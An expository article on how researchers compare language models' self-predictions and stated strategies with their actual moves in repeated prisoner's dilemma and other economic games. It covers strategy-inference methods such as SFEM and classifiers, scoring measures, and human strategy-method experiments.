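# What language models say they will play in economic games, and what they play

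## The games, and the three things compared: predictions, stated strategies and moves

A language model is a program that takes a text and continues it. Economic games are small decision problems in which each player's earnings depend on the other players' choices as well as their own. Since the early 2020s, researchers have described such games to language models, recorded the models' choices over many runs, and compared them with game theory or with people's choices. They can also ask a model beforehand what it would do or which rule it plays by. These answers are easy to collect, but testing whether they predict the model's moves requires some vocabulary from game theory and careful statistics.

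### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they earn 3 points each, and if both defect, they earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, so two players who care only about points will both defect and earn 1 each, instead of the 3 each they would have earned by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing their choice alone. People still cooperate in about 37% of one-shot games, according to the meta-analyses cited in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026).

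Repeating the game can make cooperation pay. In the indefinitely repeated game, the same two players face each other each round, and after every round there is a fixed continuation probability δ of another. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), which is two at δ = 0.5 and a hundred at δ = 0.99, the value that *The Memory Curse* (2026) uses in its prompts. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for good. Always cooperating against this opponent earns 3/(1 − δ) points on average. Always defecting earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an average total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9, cooperating earns 30 points and defecting earns 14. The two are equal at δ = 0.5, and below that defecting earns more. A high δ makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. *Facing the Grim Truth*, a study of people playing against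 robots, notes that many subjects always defect even where cooperation could be an equilibrium.

An announced last round also changes what theory predicts. Nobody can punish a defection in round ten of ten, so defecting there is safe. If both players expect that, they have no reason to cooperate in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A model's prediction about "a repeated game" is therefore hard to check unless the question also says how the game ends.

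In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a split of $100. If the responder accepts, both take the proposed shares. If the responder refuses, both get nothing, so a responder interested only in money takes any positive offer. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 times for the smallest offer it would accept. It answered $1 every time, a lower minimum than human responders set.

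Wang and colleagues also used a linear public-goods game. Four players start with $20 each and decide how much to put into a common project. Each player then receives half of the total, regardless of how much they gave. The game is called linear because every dollar given yields the same return, which is 50 cents to the giver and $2 to the group as a whole. Each player ends with $40 if all four give everything and $20 if nobody gives, but a player who keeps everything while the other three give everything ends with $50. The game extends the prisoner's dilemma to more players and lets each one choose how much to cooperate.

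### Strategies

A move is a single choice. A strategy is a rule that gives a move, or a probability of cooperating if the player randomises, for every history. A history is the sequence of both players' moves in all earlier rounds. A ten-round prisoner's dilemma has 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4⁹ = 349,525 histories after which a player must choose, so writing a strategy out in full is impractical. The named strategies are short rules, and most depend only on the previous round. Five numbers define such a rule, called a memory-1 strategy: the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In the table, C stands for cooperate and D for defect, and each pair gives the player's own move first. The last column shows what each strategy plays over five rounds against an opponent whose moves are C, D, D, C, C.

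| Strategy | Rule | First round, then after CC, CD, DC, DD | Moves against C D D C C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | always cooperate | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | C C C C C |
| ALLD | always defect | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | D D D D D |
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move | 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 | C C D D C |
| Grim trigger (GRIM) | cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect for good | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | C C D D D |
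| Win-stay lose-shift (WSLS) | repeat the last move after a good payoff (5 or 3), change it after a bad one (1 or 0) | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 | C C D C C |

Although GRIM strictly needs a memory longer than one round, the five numbers are enough to describe it for a player who has followed it without error, because any outcome other than mutual cooperation in the last round means that the trigger has already gone off.

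Dal Bo and Frechette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that ALLD, TFT and GRIM make up most of the strategies people choose. The cooperative rules are hard to tell apart by watching play, because two steady cooperators produce the same unbroken series of Cs whether they follow ALLC, TFT, GRIM or WSLS. Their moves differ only at an off-path history, one that does not arise while both players keep to their usual strategies, such as a history with a sudden defection. Researchers who observe only ordinary play use statistical tools such as strategy frequency estimation, which estimates what share of players follows each rule on a list.

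### How a model plays

A model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) explains how a setting called temperature reshapes that distribution. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, and higher values spread the probability more evenly. At an ordinary temperature, a model given the same prompt can cooperate on one run and defect on the next. Its behavior in a situation is therefore a frequency, and estimating it takes many runs, each in a fresh conversation.

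*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure for a repeated game. The researchers turn the payoff table into a few sentences of rules, add the history so far and a question, and send it all as one prompt. The model answers with a letter, J or F. These neutral labels avoid the associations of "cooperate" and "defect". A program then calculates the scores, adds the round to the history and sends the longer prompt, for ten rounds in all. The model's only information about earlier rounds is the history in the prompt.

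The history therefore need not be real. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) described an invented previous round to each model and asked for its next move, 50 times for each possible outcome. They also asked for an opening move 50 times. The answers give the five memory-1 probabilities directly, including those for situations that friendly play would never reach. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, cooperated in all 50 opening rounds and all 50 times after mutual cooperation. It cooperated 13 times out of 50 after the other player had exploited it, 49 times after it had exploited the other player, and 28 times after mutual defection. No named strategy in the table fits these results exactly, but TFT comes closest.

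The way a study handles unreadable answers can also affect these records. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) counts an answer as a defection if the software can't read it after one retry. Wang and colleagues discard unreadable answers and keep asking until they have 100 valid ones. A model that often gets the answer format wrong would look more hostile under the first rule than under the second, and an accurate prediction of its own moves would look less accurate.

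### A prediction, a rule and a move

There are three things to collect, then, and a prompt for each might run as follows. For a move:

> Each round, you and another player pick L or R at the same time. If you both pick L, you each get 3 points. If you both pick R, you each get 1. If your picks differ, whoever picked R gets 5 and whoever picked L gets 0. Last round you picked L and the other player picked R. What do you pick now? Answer with one letter.

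For a self-prediction, which is an answer given outside the game about the move the model would make in a described situation:

> Suppose you received this message: [the text above]. Would your answer repeat your own pick from the last round? Answer yes or no.

And for a stated strategy, a rule that the player says it follows or will follow:

> You are about to play this game for several rounds against the same player. Write down the rule you will follow: your first pick, and your pick after each of the four possible results of a round.

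The prediction question is worded indirectly so that the model predicts its move instead of making it. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) point out that a model asked simply for its output could ignore the "suppose" and answer the embedded prompt. They therefore ask about a property of the answer, such as whether it would favour the more wealth-seeking option. They also check the prediction against behaviour in a separate context. If both were in one conversation, the model would have its prediction in context when it moved, and agreement might show only that it stays consistent with earlier text.

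A self-prediction covers one situation, while a stated strategy, if it is complete, implies a prediction for every history of play. Stated strategies are often incomplete. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) classified what people and AI players told each other around a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one treatment, 51.3% of the AI speakers stated tit-for-tat and 17.2% stated grim trigger, but another 28.3% announced a conditional rule without specifying it. A rule such as "I'll respond to how you play" is compatible with many different moves. Of the people the AI speakers were talking to, 79.1% stated no identifiable strategy. In the ultimatum game, a responder can state a complete strategy with one number, the minimum offer they will accept. Economists elicit complete strategies from people with the strategy method, in which players commit in advance to a response for each situation that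 may arise.

### Scoring the agreement

The obvious score, the share of cases in which the predicted move matches the actual move, is misleading whenever play is at all random. Suppose a model cooperates in 70% of runs of a prompt, and its predictions, sampled in separate conversations, are also "cooperate" 70% of the time. The predicted odds are exactly right, but the prediction and the move are independent draws, so they match only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), whereas a predictor that always answers "cooperate" is right 70% of the time.

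If a model cooperates with probability p and predicts cooperation with probability q, its prediction matches its move with probability qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). For p = 0.7 this is 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest when q = 1. Raw matching therefore scores a model higher for exaggerating its tendencies than for reporting them correctly. At p = 0.5, the match rate is 50% for any q.

A better measure is the distance between the two frequencies, |q − p|. It correctly ranks the model with the right odds, which scores 0, ahead of a constant prediction of "cooperate", which scores 0.3. With several histories, the distances are averaged. If Llama 3.3 had declared tit-for-tat before producing the record above, the five gaps would be 0, 0, 0.26, 0.02 and 0.56, an average of 0.17. If it had declared grim trigger, the average would be 0.36. Binder and colleagues use a similar measure, the mean absolute deviation,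 with 20 samples per prompt. Weighting the histories equally is a choice, and it counts a history that hardly ever arises as heavily as one that arises every round.

Even this distance is rarely zero in practice. With 50 predictions and 50 moves, a model whose true odds are 70% on both sides will show an average gap of about 7 points from sampling luck alone. Frequencies also don't always show how a model chooses. Foster gave Google's Gemma 4 a game whose payoffs favoured neither option and had it reason before each answer. The model took the first-listed option in all 1,440 replies. Foster had swapped the order in half the prompts, so the pooled share was exactly 50%, even though the model was not randomising. With such a model, a prediction question that lists the options in the opposite order from the game could create a large gap or hide one.

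Some studies keep the sign of the difference, which shows whether a model overestimates or underestimates its own behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) compares self-reported with actual rates of altruistic choice. The self-reported rate was 33 points higher than the actual rate for xAI's Grok 4 Fast and 5 points lower for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Overestimates and underestimates cancel when averaged across situations, so the signed difference can supplement the absolute difference but can't replace it.

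A small distance still doesn't establish that a model's answer reflects anything particular to that model. Nearly all the models that Pal and colleagues tested cooperate in the first round and after mutual cooperation, so "I would cooperate" is a safe answer for any of them in those situations. A test therefore needs a baseline predictor that makes the same forecasts without consulting the model. Binder and colleagues use the most common answer to a type of question. If a model completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always guessing "even" scores 80%, and the model's self-predictions have to score higher than that. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) uses the average behaviour of other models. I think this is the more informative comparison for games, because models differ so much in them. Affonso measured cooperation rates from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for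 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A forecast of 37% for both, the human one-shot figure, would miss each by about 35 points, so a model's own answer could do much better.

Researchers interpret these comparisons in three ways. The first view is that models can predict their own moves, at least in simple tasks and after training, because they have privileged access. This means they can use information about their own behaviour that an outside observer with the same behavioural data cannot. Binder and colleagues supply the main evidence for this view. The second view, stated in the subtitle of *Strangers to Themselves*, is that what a model says about itself is generic and so reveals little about how that particular model will act. The third view is that the gap between predictions and moves comes largely from the wording of the questions. Adding a single sentence made all five of Pal and colleagues'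 models defect almost constantly, and a prediction prompt always differs from a game prompt by more than a sentence.

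## How a strategy is inferred from a record of moves

Testing a stated strategy requires an estimate of the strategy behind the moves. Economists faced this problem long before language models, because players in a repeated game reveal only their moves, and a few moves can fit many strategies. Some experimenters ask people to write their strategies down, while others let people play freely and infer the strategies from their moves. The standard tool for this inference is the strategy frequency estimation method (SFEM), which Dal Bo and Frechette introduced in 2011.

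### Strategy frequency estimation

The researcher starts with a list of candidate strategies. Anwar and Georgalos used six in *Playing Against the Machine*: ALLC, ALLD, TFT, GRIM, WSLS and T2, which punishes a defection for two rounds and then cooperates again. For each player and each candidate, the researcher works out what the candidate would have played in each round, given the earlier rounds.

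The method assumes that a player follows one candidate strategy throughout and makes the wrong move in any round with a small probability γ, independently of the other rounds. A move that agrees with the candidate has probability 1 − γ, and a move that disagrees has probability γ. Multiplying these probabilities over all rounds gives the likelihood of the player's moves under that candidate.

In this example, γ = 0.1, the opponent plays C C D C C C, and the subject plays C C C D C C.

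| Candidate | Moves it calls for | Disagreements | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | C C C D C C | 0 | 0.9⁶ = 0.531 |
| ALLC | C C C C C C | 1 | 0.9⁵ × 0.1 = 0.059 |
| WSLS | C C C D D C | 1 | 0.9⁵ × 0.1 = 0.059 |
| GRIM | C C C D D D | 2 | 0.9⁴ × 0.1² = 0.0066 |
| ALLD | D D D D D D | 5 | 0.9 × 0.1⁵ = 0.000009 |

These moves are nine times as likely under TFT as under ALLC, and 81 times as likely as under GRIM. The GRIM row uses the full rule because the five-number version depends only on the previous round. That version would return to cooperating in round six, wrongly giving these moves a likelihood of 0.059.

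The aim is to estimate the share πₖ of an experiment's players who follow each candidate strategy k. If Pᵢ(k) is the likelihood of player i's moves under candidate k, a player drawn at random produces those moves with probability Σₖ πₖPᵢ(k). The researcher adds up the logarithms of these probabilities for all players and searches for the shares and the γ that maximize the total. Anwar and Georgalos's estimates of γ for their human players were between 0.09 and 0.17.

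Suppose ten people face the opponent above and the only candidate strategies are TFT and ALLC. Seven people play C C C D C C and three cooperate throughout. With γ fixed at 0.1, the best estimate of TFT's share is 75%. This is higher than the observed 70% because a TFT player who forgets to retaliate looks like an ALLC player, and with more TFT players than ALLC players, that mistake is expected more often than the opposite one.

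*Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) finds the shares with expectation–maximisation, a common algorithm. The algorithm starts with equal shares, calculates the probability that each record came from each candidate, averages those probabilities to get new shares, and repeats. In the ten-person example, TFT's share goes from 50% to 66%, then to 72%, and settles at 75%.

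### Records that fit several strategies equally

Now suppose that the opponent never defects and the subject cooperates in all six rounds. ALLC, TFT, GRIM and WSLS then all have a likelihood of 0.531, so the moves don't show which one the subject is using. A hundred such rounds wouldn't help, because the likelihoods would still be equal. Every division of the shares among these strategies fits equally well. If the algorithm above starts from equal shares, it will return equal shares, which a reader could easily mistake for a finding.

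This is common in practice. Anwar and Georgalos counted the rounds that came after a defection in the same game, the only rounds that help distinguish the candidate strategies. These made up 46.5% of all rounds when people played OpenAI's GPT-5.2 without communication, but only 15.8% when the two could chat before the game and mostly cooperated afterwards. In *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, subjects interpreting such records tended to infer a punishment strategy when several strategies fitted the data equally well.

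### Early estimates for language models

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) applied SFEM to Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. Each model played 100-round games against an opponent that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, and the researchers repeated each pairing 100 times. They scored each game separately from 0 to 1 against each candidate strategy, then averaged the scores. The scores for different strategies needn't add up to 1, so they measure how closely a model's play resembles each strategy, not the share of a population that uses it.

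GRIM fit Llama 3's moves best at every level of opponent cooperation. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, GRIM fit best against hostile opponents, but ALLC fit best once the opponent cooperated more than about 60% of the time.

The GRIM label is less informative than it seems. Against an opponent who cooperates half the time, a GRIM player cooperates for two rounds on average and defects for the other 98, so only the opening rounds distinguish it from ALLD.

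The switch to ALLC is also suspicious, since each of these rules already specifies how to play against every possible opponent. A single rule such as "cooperate if the other player has mostly cooperated lately" would produce both labels. Llama 2 could have followed such a rule, because the prompt listed the last ten rounds. It hardly cooperated with opponents who cooperated up to 40% of the time, and its cooperation rose most steeply when they cooperated 60% to 70% of the time, roughly as it would under a threshold rule. The candidate list had no such rule, so the method could only return the nearest ones on the list.

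### Classifiers trained on simulated play

A classifier can replace the likelihood calculation. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, simulated players who followed ALLC, ALLD, TFT or WSLS, either perfectly or with errors in 5% of rounds. They coded each round as the previous outcome plus the current move, and trained several classifiers to identify the strategy from the sequence. The best classifier, a neural network called an LSTM that reads a sequence in order, reached about 94% accuracy on the noisy games. They then ran it on ten-round games between language models and kept only the games in which it assigned each player a strategy with more than 90% probability.

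This approach assumes that real play looks like the simulated play. The classifier has to divide its probability among four strategies, so it can give a high probability to one that fits poorly if the other three fit much worse.

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most common strategies were ALLC (31.7%) and WSLS (29.6%). Llama 3.1 405B had the largest share for any single strategy, with 46.5% WSLS. GPT-4o had 34.1% WSLS, 26.4% ALLC and 10.2% ALLD. Mistral Large looked the most evenly split, with 29.9% TFT, 26.1% ALLC, 24.3% WSLS and 19.7% ALLD. In their conclusion, Huynh and colleagues say the Llama model frequently defaults to constant defection, which is hard to reconcile with these shares.

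A bigger problem is that when a record fits several strategies, the paper counts every label that fits. A game of unbroken mutual cooperation then counts once each for ALLC, TFT and WSLS. Suppose a model cooperates throughout 58% of its games, always with a partner who also cooperates, and defects throughout the other 42%. It never responds to anything, yet this method would give it 27% ALLC, 27% TFT, 27% WSLS and 19% ALLD, which is very close to Mistral Large's "balanced" profile. Mistral Large may still use a balanced mix of strategies, but the shares alone can't establish that.

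Much of the same group later used a stricter procedure on newer models in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026). They first checked which of the four rules matched a ten-round record exactly. If only one rule matched, it became the label. If several matched, an LSTM assigned one of them, and if none matched, the LSTM could assign any of the four. The table gives the percentages at the standard payoffs. Each model played against a copy of itself, with half of the players instructed "You are selfish" and half "You are cooperative".

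| Model | ALLC | TFT | WSLS | ALLD | Records that exactly one rule matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.8 | 16.8 | 20.2 | 41.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 48.5 | 10.2 | 13.8 | 27.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.0 | 17.0 | 21.2 | 3.8 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 36.8 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 54.8 | 59.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 71.0 | 4.2 | 13.5 | 11.2 | 17.5 |

Over all 24,000 records, which include a sixth model and nine other payoff scales, about 60% match no rule, 23% match exactly one and 17% match several. Among records labelled TFT, 94.6% match no rule, and among those labelled WSLS, 97.1% do. A TFT label therefore means that TFT was the nearest of four options for a player who almost certainly wasn't following it.

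The LSTM also classified nearly all the records that matched several rules as ALLC. Huynh and colleagues had counted each such record under every rule it matched. This difference probably explains some of the drop in WSLS shares between the two studies, though the studies also used different models.

Han and colleagues tested the LSTM on simulated players with higher error rates, and its accuracy was 93.6% at a 10% error rate and 81.1% at 20%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano depart from even the closest-matching rule in about 20% of rounds, so their labels are at the unreliable end of that range.

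### Estimating responses without a list

Another approach estimates the five cooperation probabilities of a memory-1 strategy instead of using named strategies. The researcher counts how often the player cooperated in rounds that followed mutual cooperation, then does the same for the other three outcomes and for opening moves. *SODE* (2026), for example, measures how strongly an agent reacts to betrayal by subtracting its cooperation rate after its partner exploited it from its rate after mutual cooperation.

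This method can describe a player who forgives a quarter of defections, which no named strategy in the table of candidates does. But it assumes that the player responds only to the previous round, and in the same way throughout the game. It therefore can't represent T2, or a model that cooperates until the announced final round and then defects.

Some situations may also never arise. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) explains how both players' five numbers together determine how often each outcome occurs in the long run. Going by the frequencies that Pal and colleagues measured with invented previous rounds, two copies of Llama 3.3 would cooperate forever, so their record would not show how they respond to the other three outcomes.

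Han and colleagues summarise the four conditional probabilities in three contrasts. *Reciprocity* is how much more often, on average, a player cooperates after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected. *Persistence* is the same difference for the player's own last move. *Matching* compares cooperation after the two players chose the same move with cooperation after they chose differently. TFT scores 1 on reciprocity and 0 on the others, and WSLS scores 1 on matching. From Pal and colleagues' frequencies, Llama 3.3 scores 0.58 on reciprocity, −0.14 on persistence and 0.16 on matching, so the model mostly responds to its partner's last move.

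In Han and colleagues' data, persistence exceeded reciprocity for all five models, and Qwen3's reciprocity was negative. They conclude that the models condition more on their own past moves than on their partner's. That may be partly an artefact of pooling. If half the players always cooperate and half always defect, persistence in the pooled record is 1, even though no player is responding to past moves. Qwen3's data are close to this case. It cooperated in 80% of rounds when told it was selfish and, strangely, in 7% when told it was cooperative, so a player's last move mainly indicates which instruction it had.

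Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Strategies from Observations in Long Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Experiments*, studied 188 people. To account for differences between players, they first clustered them by the situations they had met and how they responded. They then fitted each group with a hidden Markov model, which allows a player to pass through several phases with different responses. The method does not require a predefined list of strategies or assume that a player's behaviour stays constant, but it needs long records. They had 100 rounds per person, and found that experiments shorter than 25 rounds mostly capture people learning the game.

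### Errors of inference

The results don't show whether a strategy is missing from the list. Suppose a player follows T2 perfectly against the opponent from the first example, and so plays C C C D D C. If T2 isn't a candidate, TFT, GRIM and WSLS each mispredict one move and tie at 0.059. The method will divide such players among these three strategies, though the players follow none of them, and raise its estimate of γ to account for the mismatched moves.

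*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) matched models against 240 published strategies, whereas the studies above used lists of four to eight. A short record of moves can't distinguish between the strategies on a long list, which is partly why Anwar and Georgalos kept theirs to six.

Errors may also not behave as the method assumes. Standard SFEM gives all players the same γ. *Heterogeneous trembles and model selection in the strategy frequency estimation method* (Bland, 2025) relaxes this assumption. Language models also break the assumption that errors are independent between rounds. Foster told six models to choose between two actions with equal probability and showed them their earlier choices. Five came close to an even split, but they did so by switching actions in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, whereas a fair coin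 would switch in half. A model that spreads its departures from a rule in this way could appear to respond to its partner.

Strategies are harder to infer from short games. Fontana and colleagues found that Llama 2 took five to ten rounds to settle into defecting against an opponent who always defected, which is at least half of a ten-round game. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a match with a 75% chance of ending after each round, in which Gemini explained its opening cooperation by naming tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat and GRIM prescribe the same moves for the first two rounds, and only one such match in 16 reaches a third.

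Estimated shares also depend on the opponent. GPT-5.2's estimated TFT share ranged from 47% to 90% across Anwar and Georgalos's treatments. They attribute this range to the histories the model faced, not to a change in the model. Using the same scripted opponents for every model, as Affonso does, makes comparisons between models fair, but the scripts must include some defections to show how each model responds to them.

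### Testing a stated strategy against the moves

A model that announces tit-for-tat but is labelled ALLC hasn't necessarily contradicted itself, because both strategies produce the same moves if the partner never defects. The right test is to apply the announced rule to the actual history and count the disagreements, looking separately at the rounds where that rule and the alternative strategies call for different moves. This also guards against false agreement, since a long record of mutual cooperation fits GRIM as well as ALLC.

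A few moves that don't match the strategy are to be expected. A player who follows tit-for-tat with a 10% error rate will depart from it at least once in 65% of ten-round games, but four or more times in only about 1%. A researcher can check whether a language model's departure was a slip by giving the model the same history many times. If the model cooperates after a defection in 5 runs out of 100, it nearly always retaliates as announced. If it cooperates in 60, the announcement was wrong about that situation.

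The comparison also has to be made player by player. If half of a group announced TFT and played GRIM, and the other half did the reverse, the announced and estimated shares of each strategy would match exactly even though every announcement was false.

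## What people say they will play and what they play

People don't always follow their own plans, so experiments with people show how closely we can reasonably expect a language model's play to match its plan. Economists have asked people for whole strategies since 1967, when Reinhard Selten introduced the strategy method. According to *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011), experimenters had until then asked subjects to play a game and write down a reason for every choice. Selten's subjects first played the game until they understood it. Each then wrote a complete strategy, discussed it with the experimenters and revised it as the experiment went on. Most later experimenters have dropped the practice rounds and the discussion, and ask only for a response to each situation that may arise.

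The method also collects responses to rare situations. In one of Charness and Rabin's games, the first player could end the game with 550 points for each player or let the second player choose between two other divisions. Only 5 of 66 first players let the second player choose. The researchers had asked every second player in advance, so they had 66 answers instead of the five they would have had with direct response, the ordinary procedure.

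Under standard game theory, a player should choose the same response in advance as when the situation arises. The economist Alvin Roth doubted that people do, because people who must submit a whole strategy think about each situation differently from people who can concentrate on the ones that occur.

### Comparing plans with direct responses

In 2000, Brandts and Charness tested whether the second player in a game acts differently when responding to a move they have seen than when stating a response to each possible move. They used the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a game in which both players do worst if neither gives way. None of the five comparisons between the methods came close to a significant difference. In their 2011 survey, they collected 29 such comparisons across many games. Sixteen found no difference, nine had mixed results and four found a difference.

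Newer experiments with the prisoner's dilemma mostly agree. Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta (2025), in *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, had groups of five move one after another. Some players didn't know their place in the sequence and saw only how many of the previous two players had cooperated. The same people played under both methods, and their cooperation rates did not differ significantly between the two.

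A study can also find "no significant difference" because its sample is small. In a set of simple ultimatum games in the survey, responders rejected 44% of unequal offers when they faced them and 30% when they answered in advance, but the experiment was too small for any individual comparison to reach significance. *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method I* reads the same survey more critically, stressing that a considerable fraction of the studies found differences that were both statistically significant and economically important.

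Most of these experiments also compare one group's plans with another group's moves, so they can't show whether individuals follow their own plans.

### Plans for the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Dal Bó and Fréchette collected plans and moves from the same people, in three phases. Subjects first played repeated games directly. They then specified a plan, with an opening move and a response to each of the four possible outcomes of a round, but could still make a different move. This let them see what their plan would do and correct it. In the last phase, the plan played for them, which gave them a financial reason to get it right. In another treatment, subjects chose their plan from a list that included more complex strategies.

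Asking people for plans did not change how much they cooperated. Dal Bó and Fréchette also used the plans to check SFEM against strategies they already knew. SFEM recovered those strategies fairly well, but only under certain conditions. Montero-Porras and colleagues note that Dal Bó and Fréchette's subjects did not choose win-stay lose-shift, yet some people in the 100-round experiment played in a way that resembled it. The two experiments had different subjects and payoffs, so this is only a hint that people play strategies they wouldn't choose from a list.

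In *Constructing Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Romero and Rosokha (2017) let subjects build longer plans from if-then rules. Each rule names a recent sequence of both players' moves and the move to make after it. If several rules match the history, the one with the longest sequence applies. Every plan has a rule for the first round and a default for when no other rule matches. Grim trigger takes three rules: cooperate first, cooperate after mutual cooperation, and otherwise defect.

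The experiment had the same three phases, with 60 games and a continuation probability of 0.95. In games 11 to 20, one group wrote rules while the other still played directly. The group that wrote rules cooperated in 61% of rounds and the group that played directly in 66%, which is not a significant difference.

Before the rules became binding, subjects could override them, and did so in 4% of choices overall and only 2% in the last game. These figures somewhat overstate how well subjects kept to their plans. The screen showed the move that the rules called for, with a button to confirm it, and subjects could edit their rules in the middle of a game. Someone who changed a rule to defect, then confirmed the defection, counted as following the plan. The 4% therefore measures departures from the latest version of a plan, and departures from the original must have been at least as common. Romero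 and Rosokha also analysed only 82 of their 116 subjects, a group they had formed whose members scored at least 18 out of 20 on a quiz about the game and the interface.

About 60% of the plans matched none of 20 standard strategies exactly, so Romero and Rosokha grouped plans that would make similar moves against the same opponents and labelled each group with the nearest standard strategy. The table compares the percentages with SFEM's estimates from games in which the plans were binding.

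| Strategy | From the plans | Estimated from the moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 33 |
| Grim trigger | 21 | 12 |
| Always defect | 12 | 12 |
| Tit-for-tat, but defecting first | 12 | 10 |
| Two defections for each defection | 9 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat after two defections in a row | 6 | 7 |
| Always cooperate | 4 | 6 |

The two columns are close, except for grim trigger. Nobody could depart from their plan in these games, so the nine-point gap must come from the difference between the two classification methods. A gap of that size between a model's announced and estimated strategies would therefore be weak evidence that the model didn't play as it said it would.

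Forty of the 82 subjects at some point also had a rule in their plans to defect after two or more rounds of mutual cooperation, perhaps to test whether they could exploit the other player. The estimates could miss such a rule because it rarely applies, so a plan that contains it can look like tit-for-tat or grim trigger in most rounds. But using it once can end cooperation for good. When Romero and Rosokha simulated the games without any rules based on more than one round of play, cooperation in the last four rounds rose from 54% to 66%.

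Gill and Rosokha gave 394 students a shorter task in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026). At the start of each of 25 repeated games, the students chose one of ten strategies described to them, and that strategy then played for them. In the first and last games, they also estimated which strategies the others would choose. These estimates make it possible to distinguish people who choose the same strategy for different reasons. One person may always defect because they expect the others to choose at random, and another because they expect everyone to defect.

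Students couldn't depart from their chosen strategies, which determined every move. Gill and Rosokha rely on the earlier experiments for evidence that people choose roughly the strategies they would have played. Their own data resemble direct play in most respects, except that cooperation stayed roughly level from game to game when its rewards were high. Asking players for their strategies has a clear advantage over inferring them here, because SFEM needs many games in which a player's strategy stays the same and so can't reveal what an inexperienced player intends in the first one.

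All three designs require people to have a complete plan. Cooper and Kagel (2023), in *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, suspected that people don't make one unless asked. They had 58 two-person teams play against each other and recorded the teammates' chats. The teams rarely discussed a full strategy. They typically planned to cooperate a few times and switch to defecting if the other team kept defecting, but didn't plan what to do after that.

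Cooper and Kagel could nearly always match a team's initial plan to a named strategy. The cooperative plans were mainly grim trigger and more lenient versions of it, whereas SFEM estimates based on the moves put more weight on variants of tit-for-tat. The difference arose because teams improvised. A team that had begun to defect might try cooperating again to get the other team to cooperate too, and the resulting moves looked like tit-for-tat even though nobody had planned it.

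These teams had no plan for the situation they were in, so they weren't breaking one. A model that writes "I'll cooperate and see what happens" may also have no plan for what comes next. Asking it for a move after every possible outcome would produce a testable answer, but might also create a plan that the model would not otherwise have had.

### Why plans and moves differ

The most popular explanation for a gap is that people plan calmly but get angry when someone actually cheats them. Brandts and Charness judged that 22 of their 29 comparisons involved emotions. Four of those 22 found a difference and none of the other seven did, but with so few studies that could easily be chance.

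The evidence is stronger for punishment. In all five experiments that allowed the comparison, people punished more, or rejected more unfair offers, when they responded to an actual move than when they decided in advance. In a 2003 experiment by Brandts and Charness, players could punish a partner who had lied and then made an unfavourable choice. They did so 28% of the time when they decided in advance and 56% of the time when they decided afterwards. Brosig and colleagues found that no one planned to pay a small cost to punish a selfish move, but 42% did so when they faced one.

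*Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II* (Chen and Schonger, 2023) argues that such gaps are a problem for the theory behind the method, since the two procedures are equivalent only in terms of money. A person may want to punish someone who has cheated them, but get no satisfaction from planning to punish someone who probably won't cheat them.

However, a much larger experiment did not find the punishment gap. *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026) reports on over 8,000 online participants who played either a prisoner's dilemma or a simple ultimatum game, with one player moving first in each. Participants were about as likely to reject an unfair offer or reward cooperation when they decided in advance as when they responded to the other player's actual move. Online participants in a neutrally worded game may be less angry than students in a laboratory, so the earlier results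 could still be right for more heated situations, but those results don't support a general rule that people punish more than they plan to.

The same experiment gives the best evidence on misunderstanding. People who answered in advance were less likely to reward a defection or reject a fair offer. Few people have a reason to do either, so the researchers interpret these choices as mistakes. If they are right, some of the gap between plans and moves comes from careless moves, and the plan is the better guide to what a person wants.

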